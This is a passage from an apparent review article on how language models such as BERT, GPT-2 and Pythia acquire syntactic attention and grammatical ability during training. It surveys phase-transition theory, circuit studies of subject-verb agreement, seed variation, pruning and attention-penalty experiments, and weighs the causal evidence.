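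$$\mathcal{E}(m) \approx \mathcal{E}(0) - \frac{C}{2}m^2$$

First consider a fixed dataset. The training objective adds up the errors over all the sequences, so more data increase the benefit of alignment, while the weight penalty stays the same. Per dimension, the part of the objective that depends on $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

While $\alpha C$ is smaller than λ, the penalty keeps the best small alignment at zero. Specialisation starts when $\alpha C$ reaches λ, at $\alpha_c = \lambda/C$.

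Now consider training without a weight penalty, with new data at every step. Near the top of the ridge, the slope is proportional to $m$, so the alignment grows exponentially with time τ:

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, up to a constant. The starting alignment is accidental. If η is the size of the initial weights, it is about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, and reaching an alignment of about 1 takes a time of $\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/C$. We can put the two results together:

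$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} = \frac{\tau}{\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} = \frac{1}{C}$$

The equality is exact only in a limit where $D$ is infinite, the initial weights are vanishingly small and λ is very large.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, calculated the curvature for this kind of model. With the error defined as above and a feature of variance ν, their result becomes

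$$C = \frac{\nu\,(L-1)(1-2/L)}{H L^2}$$

Catteau and colleagues ran simulations with ν = 8, five tokens, two heads, $D$ = 5,000, η = 0.001 and λ = 3, which give a curvature $C$ of 0.384. The predicted data threshold is 3/0.384, or 7.8 sequences per dimension, which is about 39,000 sequences. The predicted time threshold is $\ln(\sqrt{5000}/0.001)/0.384$, or 29.1. After rescaling, both thresholds should lie near $1/C$ = 2.6, and in the simulations they did.

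Exponential growth can also make a long plateau end suddenly. In this example, the alignment starts at about 0.000014 and is still only about 0.03 at τ = 20, then climbs to about 1 in the remaining 9 units of time. Because the error depends on the square of the alignment, the early growth barely changes the loss. If syntactic attention in BERT grows in this way, even Chen and colleagues' threshold-free measure would seem to jump.

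What the two thresholds share is $C$, and they react differently to everything else:

| Change | Sequences needed | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,000 | 29.1 |
| Feature variance halved to 4 | 78,000 | 58.2 |
| λ doubled to 6 | 78,000 | 29.1 |
| Initial weights ten times smaller | 39,000 | 35.1 |

A weak feature takes longer to learn and needs more data, but a long delay during training does not mean that data are scarce. Under the model, BERT could have seen enough text in its first few thousand steps and still not develop syntactic attention until step 20,000. Because a feature's strength affects both training time and data requirements, it is less surprising that head specialisation appears abruptly as either training time or the amount of data increases.

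### Specialisation during training

Sagitova and colleagues had already followed the same kind of model over training time, with new sequences at every step. When the signal has a constant part, all the heads first move towards it together, then separate and learn the remaining features from strongest to weakest. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, two heads and a flipping feature, the heads began to learn the constant direction at about time 1 and separated at about time 10. In between, the difference between them stayed near zero.

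The second stage is slow because the heads start out almost identical. The average gradient doesn't separate identical heads, so training has to amplify tiny random differences in their starting weights. When every step uses new sequences, this takes more data as well as more time. The number of sequences needed grows somewhat faster than $D$ for learning the constant direction and somewhat faster than $D \ln D$ for specialisation. With a fixed dataset, the critical number of sequences is a constant multiple of $D$.

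Sagitova and colleagues also describe specialisation over time as a true phase transition. They conjecture that the separation time, divided by $\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$, approaches a fixed value as $D$ grows, whatever the random starting weights. They have not proved this, though a heuristic argument and simulations support it.

Their model also raises a problem for measures such as UAS. With ordinary softmax attention, each of its heads learns a mixture of features, such as the first plus the second or the first minus the second, instead of specializing in one. If BERT's heads mixed syntactic relations similarly, they could together represent the relations well even though no single head scored highly on any one. The small classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on all 144 heads did far better than the best single head, which is at least compatible with this.

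### Positional and semantic attention

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied a model whose best solution switches from attention based on where tokens are to attention based on what they contain. The model has only one attention head, so this change does not involve heads separating from each other.

The main example uses sentences of only two tokens. The target output mixes the tokens partly according to a fixed table of positions and partly according to their content. When the mixture is 30% positional and there is little training data, the solution with the lowest training loss aligns with the position vectors and ignores the content feature. Above a critical amount of data, measured by α, the lowest-loss solution aligns with the content feature and ignores the position vectors. The more positional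 the target, the more data the model needs before it switches.

At this transition, one minimum of the loss becomes lower than another, so the best solution changes abruptly. In Catteau and colleagues' model, the heads move apart gradually from a common starting point. Learning about content also improves predictions. With too little data, the attention layer does worse than a linear model that uses only positions, and it beats that model only at or beyond the point where the best solution switches.

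However, Cui and colleagues' theory describes which solution is best but gives little basis for predicting which one training will find. In their main experiments, they started gradient descent either at the position vectors or at the correct content feature, and the second requires knowing the answer in advance. From random starting weights, training could end in either solution or get stuck in another one. Catteau and colleagues' simulations are stronger here because they reached the predicted solutions from random starts.

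This switch is weak evidence that BERT learns positions first and grammar later. Cui and colleagues supplied fixed position vectors that already distinguished the two places perfectly, whereas BERT has to learn its position embeddings from scratch. Their content-based solution also discards position, which a head that tracks syntax needs. The target in their example mixes position and content, but neither of the two solutions they found aligns with both the position vectors and the content feature.

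## Do left-to-right language models learn grammar in the same way?

Unlike a masked model, a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 predicts every word in a passage using only the words before it, so it never has to tell identical mask markers apart.

In the few left-to-right models where researchers have measured UAS, it again jumps shortly before BLiMP accuracy climbs, and penalizing syntactic attention again lowers BLiMP scores. BERT's steep drop in loss does not seem to occur in these models. The parts of the network that handle subject-verb agreement keep changing long after the ability has levelled off.

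Few studies directly compare left-to-right and bidirectional models. Graichen and colleagues reviewed papers on syntax in transformers and found that 59% studied only bidirectional models such as BERT, 28% studied only left-to-right models, and 13% studied both.

### Does structure still come first?

Aoyama and Wilcox measured UAS in small GPT-2 models they trained themselves and in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In these models a word can't attend to later words, so each pair of words has one attention weight instead of two. The weights are also hard to compare, because the tenth word in a passage divides its attention among ten words and the thousandth among a thousand. Correcting for this made little difference to the results.

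In Pythia, UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy started climbing steeply right after. The order was less clear in a two-layer GPT-2, where BLiMP accuracy began rising at about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million, around the time UAS jumped, and then rose again. This small model therefore gained some of its grammatical ability before syntactic attention formed, perhaps from statistics about short word sequences.

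Both kinds of left-to-right model reached the jump sooner than BERT did:

| Model | Updates before UAS jumps | Text processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | about 20,000 | 2.6 billion tokens |
| Pythia | about 250 | 0.5 billion tokens |
| Two-layer GPT-2 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 16 to 64 million tokens |

The table shows that syntactic attention doesn't appear after a fixed number of updates or tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox reached the same conclusion by changing only the batch size. The models in the table differ in size, batch size and learning rate, so it can't show that reading direction causes the differences in timing.

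UAS is also less closely tied to prediction in these models. BERT predicts a hidden verb at the verb's own position, so attention from that position to the subject can help it choose between "is" and "are". A left-to-right model predicts the verb at the previous word's position. After "The guard that liked the doctor", it predicts the verb at "doctor", so the useful attention runs from "doctor" to "guard". No dependency link joins those two words, so UAS does not count this attention. Once the model has read "is", attention from "is" to "guard" does count, but by then it can only help predict later words.

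The loss curve also looks different. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026), the training loss of a small left-to-right model fell smoothly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Grammatical skills improved at various points along the way. This fits the word-order explanation of BERT's plateau, since a model that predicts each word only from the words before it gets information about word order from the start.

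Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tracked syntax and meaning in the internal vectors of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model during training. To isolate syntax, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. The syntactic averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the sentence vectors very early in training, while the share for meaning grew later.

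This only weakly supports "syntax first". Sentences with matching parts of speech often have words like "the" in the same places, so their vectors would be similar even if the model had learned no grammar. Pythia's training text is also mostly English, so the model may simply have needed more training to process the Turkish and Arabic translations.

### From the commonest verb to the right one

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* tracked several sizes of Pythia, with ten runs of each, on sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". It scored sentences separately by whether the subject and the noun nearer the verb were singular or plural.

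At first the models chose whichever form of the verb was more common, preferring "is" to "are" but "know" to "knows". Around steps 128 to 512 they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. With "is" and "are", accuracy rose for sentences where both nouns were plural and fell where a singular subject preceded a plural noun. People make similar mistakes, which psycholinguists call agreement attraction. After this stage, the models' accuracy improved in every condition. The average over all conditions rose much more gradually than the separate scores and did not show the declines.

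Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reported a closer study of the same ability. They used ten runs of Pythia-410m, which has 410 million parameters, and one run of the larger Pythia-1b. Their test pairs differ only in the number of the subject:

- The key to the cabinet (is)
- The keys to the cabinet (are)

A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both sentences. Through step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the median for Pythia-410m was 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%), and Pythia-1b scored 99.0%.

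The scoring makes this rise look more abrupt than it would on BLiMP. A model that always chooses the singular gets one sentence right in each pair, so it scores 0% here but would score 50% under the usual scoring. A model that follows the nearest noun also scores 0%, because "cabinet" is the same in both sentences. The score can therefore stay near zero while a model moves from one early strategy to the next, and it rises only when the model starts to use the subject to choose the verb.

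Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the jump in UAS came near step 256. Reliable agreement came later, between steps 512 and 2,000. The two appeared in the same order in BERT, but the Pythia timings come from two separate studies that used different texts.

Accuracy later fell slightly to a median of 91.7% at the end of training. In Pythia-1b, which finished at 94.8%, the remaining errors were on sentences where the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, so some agreement attraction evidently survives.

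### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues then looked for the circuit, the set of model components that together produce the behaviour. A circuit for agreement has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, move that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely.

To test a candidate circuit, they start from the agreement gap $G$. This is the average of $\ln(p_{\text{right}}/p_{\text{wrong}})$, where the right verb is the one that fits the first sentence of the pair. They then interfere with the circuit in two ways. To test necessity, they replace its activations with their average values, which removes the information about number. To test sufficiency, they replace its activations with those from the other sentence in the pair, and leave everything else alone:

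$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{first}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{second}}}$$

For the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap is 3.48 on the first sentence, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the second sentence, the gap is -3.48. Averaging out the identified circuit reduced the gap on the first sentence to 0.76, which made the right verb only about twice as probable. Necessity is (3.48 - 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in the circuit's activations from the second sentence changed the gap to -2.29, which made the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the right one, although the input was still the first sentence. Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%.

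The circuit that produces these numbers contains 18 neurons (units in the feed-forward networks) and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plurals. The head carries this information forward, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms, though some of them work against agreement. Almost all of the head's effect comes from a single direction in its output.

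The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, but it fails when an adverb such as "often" comes just before the verb. Yao and colleagues picked some of the neurons by hand and say that other routes carry part of the signal. The circuit describes the main route in one model well, but a smaller or stronger circuit may exist.

"Necessary" here means only that a trained model relies on the head at one checkpoint, which is a narrower meaning than in the BERT experiments. The model might still have learned agreement without that head, a possibility that training with a penalty can test.

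### The circuit changes while the behaviour holds steady

The circuit was far larger when agreement first appeared. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by how strongly they seemed to support the right verb. They then estimated how many of the top neurons they needed for both scores to reach 50%. They also scored every attention head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. For Pythia-1b:

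| Step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The neuron counts are rough because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The rise from 21 to 41 may therefore mean little, but the fall from 555 is too large to be explained by interpolation. The head that led at step 2,000 ended with a score of 4%, and many of the neurons that had fed it now fed its replacement.

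The ten runs of Pythia-410m followed a similar course. All ten needed hundreds of neurons at step 2,000, and eight needed fewer than 50 at the end. The leading head changed in six runs, and in every run the set of top three heads at the end differed from the set at step 2,000.

Two of these runs had sudden spikes in their loss late in training. In one of them, agreement accuracy barely fell, yet none of the 12 neurons needed for agreement at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. The same ability can evidently depend on different neurons even within a single run.

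BERT's syntactic heads may change places in the same way, since the level UAS curve after its transition does not rule that out.

A different method also shows models changing internally while their scores stay stable. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. The shared list lets researchers follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next.

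They estimated how much switching off each feature would reduce the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint, and then divided the effect into shares. If a feature had effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints, its shares would be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In Pythia-1b, BLiMP accuracy on agreement went from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about level until the end of training at 286 billion. The features kept changing throughout:

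| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training progressed, features for particular words and fragments mattered less, and features for grammatical categories mattered more. People described each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, which is partly subjective, so the general trend is more reliable than any one label. Bayazit and colleagues examined only the middle layer, and they approximated most effects with gradients instead of switching every feature off.

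### Familiar phrases come first

A model might get "this sketch" right because the phrase was in its training data, or because it has learned that "this" needs a singular noun. Muckatira and colleagues tried to separate these cases in models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, which they trained for 2,000 steps on web text.

For each BLiMP pair, they took the shortest phrase that contains both the changed word and the word it has to agree with. In "Raymond is selling this sketch", with the unacceptable version "this sketches", the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either one occurred word for word in the training text, the pair went into the exposed group. All other pairs went into the unexposed group. The lag is the number of steps between the exposed group reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed group doing so. In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model it was:

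| BLiMP test | Example phrase | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement 1 | this sketch | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner-noun agreement 2 | | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject-verb agreement 1 | Paula references | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject-verb agreement 2 | students perform | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | the mushroom went | 500, 600, 500 |
| Raising with "there" | there is soon to | 500, 400, 400 |

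The researchers compare this lag to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. To check that group sizes did not cause the lag, they randomly split each test into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. For the five tests that showed a lag, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two runs.

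The random splits do not rule out word frequency as an explanation, because they mix common and rare words equally. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Splitting the pairs into groups with matching word frequencies would be a better test. The exposure labels are also imprecise, since a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had mastered it, or if only the ungrammatical phrase occurred.

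The choice of tests limits the claim further. Muckatira and colleagues started with all 67 BLiMP tests and excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80%. Further filters left six, and they dropped the second determiner-noun test from the main analysis because it had no lag. The lag in "five of five" tests is therefore partly a result of this selection, and five of six is the fairer count. It is unknown whether the other 61 tests would show a lag.

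They also measured attention from the changed word back to the word it depends on, such as from "sketch" to "this". The increases were largest in a few heads, which differed between tests. On the first subject-verb test, only one of the model's 64 heads gained more than 0.2. These heads resemble the specialised heads in BERT. But the model assigns a probability to "sketch" before "sketch" attends to "this", so this attention cannot have made it favour the right form. Attention at the preceding word, which Yao and colleagues tested, is more informative.

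### Training data can decide which rule a model learns

A model that has learned more than familiar phrases may still have learned the wrong rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small left-to-right transformers on artificial English in which two rules fit the examples equally well. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and in the training questions these were always the same word.

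New sentences show which rule the model learned. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, depends on the sentence's structure, while the other depends only on word order.

Whether the model learned the structural rule depended on the statements in the training set that it only had to copy. Some statements have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All 50 runs failed to learn the rule when none of the copied statements had such a clause, but most runs learned it when all of them did. These clauses vary the distance between subject and verb, which makes it inefficient to rely on nearby words.

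Mixtures of the two kinds of statement produced unstable results. With the same data, some runs settled on one rule and scored 100% on the new sentences, some settled on the other and scored 0%, and others swung back and forth during training. The models memorised the sentence structures in the copied statements when there were fewer than five, were unstable with 5 to 20, and reliably settled on a rule with 50 or more. Every run had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training, so neither that score nor the training loss showed which rule a run had learned.

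Something similar may have happened in the three normal BERT runs. Their losses were almost identical at step 300,000, but their BLiMP scores varied enough to give a standard error of 0.05, possibly because the runs settled on different rules for some constructions. The link to syntactic heads is a guess, however, because the artificial language has only 72 words and Qin and colleagues did not measure attention.

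### Has anyone suppressed syntactic attention in a left-to-right model?

Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens with Chen and colleagues' regularizer, using penalties of λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. Without a penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With the weaker penalty, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With the stronger one, it hardly rose.

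From about the point where UAS would normally have jumped, the model trained without a penalty had the highest BLiMP accuracy and the one with the stronger penalty had the lowest. The central finding from BERT, that penalizing syntactic attention during training makes a model worse at grammar, therefore holds in at least one small left-to-right model.

The comparison between the two penalties also complicates that finding. Both models ended with UAS close to zero, yet their BLiMP scores differed. The brief rise in UAS under the weaker penalty may have left a lasting benefit, or the stronger penalty may do damage unrelated to syntactic attention. The second possibility is a concern because the penalty applies only to pairs of words with a dependency link. In a sentence like the one about the guard and the doctor, it would not affect the attention that selects the verb. Testing whether an agreement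 head like the one in Pythia still forms under the penalty would help show what the penalty removes.

Aoyama and Wilcox did not compare BLiMP scores between models with equal losses, a comparison that gave the best evidence in BERT that the damage was specific to grammar. They also never rewarded syntactic attention, so Chen and colleagues' finding about too much of it remains untested in left-to-right models. The effect of lifting the penalty early is also untested in these models.

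## Does syntactic attention cause grammatical ability?

Syntactic attention probably contributes to BERT's grammatical ability, but the experiments do not isolate it as the cause. The best evidence is that BERT scores lower on BLiMP when a penalty discourages syntactic attention throughout training. The main doubt is that the penalty may also remove something else, especially attention to nearby words.

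Chen and colleagues claim that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. Four kinds of evidence bear on this:

| Evidence | Finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | In BERT, UAS jumps before BLiMP accuracy climbs | Weak, because a shared cause could produce the same order |
| Correlation across seeds | None in 25 finished BERT models | Weak evidence against the claim, because the models are so similar |
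| Removal from a finished model | In translation models, syntactic heads are among the last to go | Limited, because a model can depend on heads it did not need in order to learn |
| Intervention during training | Penalising syntactic attention lowers BERT's BLiMP accuracy | Moderate, because the penalty may affect more than syntax |

### Order in time

In all three normal runs, BLiMP accuracy climbed after syntactic attention formed, which supports the claim that syntactic attention causes grammatical ability. The opposite order would have been evidence against it. But a third change could have caused both.

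Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with left-to-right models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that again. These heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just when the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this period, the loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 lower.

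Olsson and colleagues warned that a "shared latent variable" could explain the coincidence. For example, the models might have been learning to combine information across layers, which would make both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. In BERT, learning to use word order is an obvious candidate, since both syntactic attention and sentence judgements depend on it.

### Why is there no correlation across seeds?

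Chen and colleagues found no relation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or MLM loss across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. If syntactic attention improves grammar, we might expect the models with more of it to score higher on BLiMP.

They report an R² of -317 for BLiMP accuracy and -2,821 for the loss. Neither can be a squared correlation, which always lies between 0 and 1. The general definition of R² does allow negative values:

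$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the observed value for model $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted value and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the observed values. If the predictions come from a straight line fitted to the same data by least squares, R² equals the squared correlation. Other predictions can be worse than guessing the average every time, which makes R² negative. A value of -317 means the squared error was 318 times as large as it would have been from guessing the average.

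Using each model's BLiMP score directly as a prediction of its UAS would give an R² of about this size. If UAS averages 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.023, and every model scores 0.835 on BLiMP, each prediction is about 0.415 too high and R² is about -325. If the prediction is instead a loss of 1.6, R² is about -2,600. This is only a guess at what happened, but an R² calculated this way would reflect the different scales of the measures and would not show whether they are correlated. The scatter plots are better evidence, and they show no clear trend.

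A weak relation could still have gone undetected. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time.

Syntactic attention could also have a strong effect on BLiMP accuracy without correlating with it across the 25 models, if all of them have more than good accuracy requires. Similarly, a car needs fuel to run, but among cars with at least a quarter of a tank, the amount of fuel does not predict speed.

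The MultiBERTs models also have nearly identical BLiMP scores, which leaves little variation in grammatical ability to explain. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared fifty training runs of left-to-right models, likewise found that language modelling performance was largely stable across seeds.

Induction heads show how correlation and intervention can give different answers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models, whose best heads all had high induction scores, from 0.869 to 0.978. The rank correlation between these scores and the benefit that the models got from context was 0.57, which is not significant with only eight models. Yet disabling the single best induction head significantly reduced copying in three of them, compared with disabling random heads. (The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models.)

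The lack of correlation in BERT is therefore evidence against the idea that small differences in UAS matter among well-trained models, but it is at most weak evidence against the idea that a model needs some syntactic attention.

### What if some seeds learn the rule and others do not?

Comparing seeds would be more informative if the runs differed more. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which runs do differ more. They trained small left-to-right transformers to turn statements into questions, the same task Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis had used, with 80 seeds for each setting. On the test questions, a model that follows the structural rule scores 100%, and one that follows the rule based on word order scores 0%.

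When 90% of the statements favoured the structural rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer models split, with most at 100% and some at 0%. With only 10% of the statements favouring the structural rule, some seeds still scored between 80% and 100%, while others scored 0%. The split also appeared in the loss on the test questions, so it did not come from a threshold in the scoring.

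This makes small samples risky, and Chen and colleagues had three runs of each BERT model. If each run has an even chance of learning a rule, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the result will look more reliable than it is.

Similar training losses do not rule out a split either. Zhao and colleagues randomized the weights of the last attention layer and output layer in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies with different seeds and trained them further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When the mixture contained enough multiple-choice questions for some copies to succeed, the copies split into separate groups by their performance on those questions, but their overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

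A good dataset size for comparing seeds would be near the one at which syntactic attention first appeared in Catteau and colleagues' small BERT, because UAS varied most between seeds there. If the runs that developed syntactic attention also did better on BLiMP than the others, that correlation would be much more informative than one among 25 nearly identical models. It would still not prove causation, since a run that learned word order early might do better on both.

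### Removing heads from a finished model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested which heads translation models need. They concentrated on the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it found the words in some grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best positional rule.

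They then multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

In an English-Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates, which removes the corresponding heads, lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with clear positional or syntactic functions were removed last. As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads also began to track syntax. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) likewise found that trained models could lose many heads with little harm, and that some layers needed only one.

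Chen and colleagues object that a network may be unable to recover from losing a structure even if it never truly relied on that structure. Suppose an early head adds a vector $v$ to a word's representation and a later layer subtracts it, so that together they contribute nothing. If we remove the head, the later layer still subtracts $v$, and the network's predictions get worse. The head would then seem important, although the network could have learned to do just as well without either component.

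This objection is weaker against Voita and colleagues' method than against simply switching a head off, because the encoder kept training while the gates closed and could have learned to stop subtracting $v$. However, the researchers froze the decoder, the part that writes the translation, which had learned to work with the original encoder. They also measured translation quality, which depends on much more than grammar.

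Pruning also does not show which heads a model needs during training. Voita and colleagues pruned a whole model to 36 heads, and it scored 29.06 BLEU. A model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of 36 heads scored 28.56. Heads that a trained model can do without may therefore still be useful during training.

Removal can also make an important function look unimportant. If several heads carry the same information, removing one of them may change very little, which may be why disrupting GPT-2's subject-verb heads had mixed effects in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*

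The result can also depend on the checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that attend to words that clarify an ambiguous word's meaning. In one model, these heads attended more to the clarifying words as the model learned to resolve the ambiguity, but disabling them at the end of training had no more effect than disabling other heads.

### Is it necessary, sufficient or just helpful?

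Intervening during training avoids some of these problems, because a model cannot become entangled with a structure that it never develops. The BERT experiments bear on three different claims about syntactic attention:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| BERT needs it for normal grammatical ability | Supported for the first 300,000 steps, if the penalty removes nothing else that matters |
| It is enough to produce grammatical ability | Not supported, because UAS levels off before BLiMP accuracy climbs |
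| More of it improves grammar | No clear gain when training rewards it |

Syntactic attention alone cannot be enough for grammatical ability, because attention only determines where a head gets its information. Between the structure onset and the capabilities onset, the model may learn to use that information, for example to choose between "build" and "builds".

The encouraged model's normal BLiMP score doesn't show how much syntactic attention alone can contribute to grammatical ability, because the model learned from as much text as the normal model. A better test would give an early checkpoint the attention patterns of a later one, as researchers have done with models that learn sums or biographies, and measure how soon BLiMP accuracy improves.

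Whether a network needs a structure also depends on what else it could use. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a built-in copying component to left-to-right models. The 1.7-billion-parameter versions copied random sequences better than ordinary models, yet in a test with 128-token sequences they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Ordinary transformers may need induction heads to copy well, but copying can also work in other ways. Similarly, a BERT that received a parser's labels as input might learn grammar with far fewer syntactic heads.

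The experiment changed attention only indirectly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. With three seeds, the difference on BLiMP is likely but not certain to be real. If it is real, the penalty caused it, but this doesn't establish that the penalty did so by removing syntactic attention.

### Does the penalty remove syntax or nearby words?

The most serious objection is that many dependency links join neighbouring words, so the penalty also discourages local attention. Chen and colleagues' suppressed model attended much less to the nearest words.

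This could lower its BLiMP score directly. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla", the subject "casseroles" determines the form of the verb and is right next to it. A model that has trouble getting information from adjacent words may choose "disgusts", even if it can use sentence structure when the words are further apart. The lower score might then show only that grammar depends on local attention, which almost nobody would dispute.

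A penalty on unlinked words at the same distances would test this, but Chen and colleagues do not describe such a control. In "Birds that live near the river build ugly nests", there are eight dependency links, and every distance offers enough unlinked pairs to match them:

| Distance in words | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | that–live, live–near, the–river, ugly–nests | Birds–that, near–the, river–build, build–ugly |
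| 2 | Birds–live, near–river, build–nests | that–near, live–the, the–build, river–ugly |
| 6 | Birds–build | that–ugly, live–nests |

A control model would be penalised for attention between four unlinked pairs at distance 1, three at distance 2 and one at distance 6. If its BLiMP accuracy fell as far as the suppressed model's, the drop would not be specific to suppressing syntactic links.

A normal model probably attends more to linked words than to unlinked ones, so the same λ would remove less attention from the control pairs. Researchers could raise λ for the control until both penalties removed the same total amount of attention, or until both models were equally good at filling in hidden words.

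It may be possible to test this without any new training. In some BLiMP pairs the decisive words are adjacent, and in others they are further apart. If the suppressed model has mainly lost local attention, it should do worst on the adjacent pairs. If it has lost syntax, it should do at least as badly on the distant ones, where local word patterns are little help. Chen and colleagues break down BLiMP results by grammatical area, but not by distance.

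The penalty could also remove less syntax than it seems to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tried to prevent induction heads by penalising their characteristic attention pattern. At two penalty strengths the pattern weakened, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from a position next to the usual one.

BERT could get around its penalty in a similar way. In "Birds build ugly nests", "ugly" is linked to "nests", but "Birds" is not linked to either. "Birds" could attend to "ugly" in one layer, and "nests" could attend to "Birds" in the next. Information about the adjective would then reach its noun through attention that the penalty doesn't cover. UAS would be low even though the model still used the relation, so the experiment would understate how much syntax matters.

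### How do Chen and colleagues respond?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention might affect some related factor. They respond mainly that the penalty applies only to syntactic links, so they expect its effects to come from changes in how the model represents syntax. But attention to nearby words also fell, so the penalty evidently had broader effects, which makes their response less convincing.

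They also allow that the cause may be a structure "strongly associated with" syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. This concession is sensible but makes the claim much weaker, because attention to nearby words and the ability to use word order are also strongly associated with syntactic attention.

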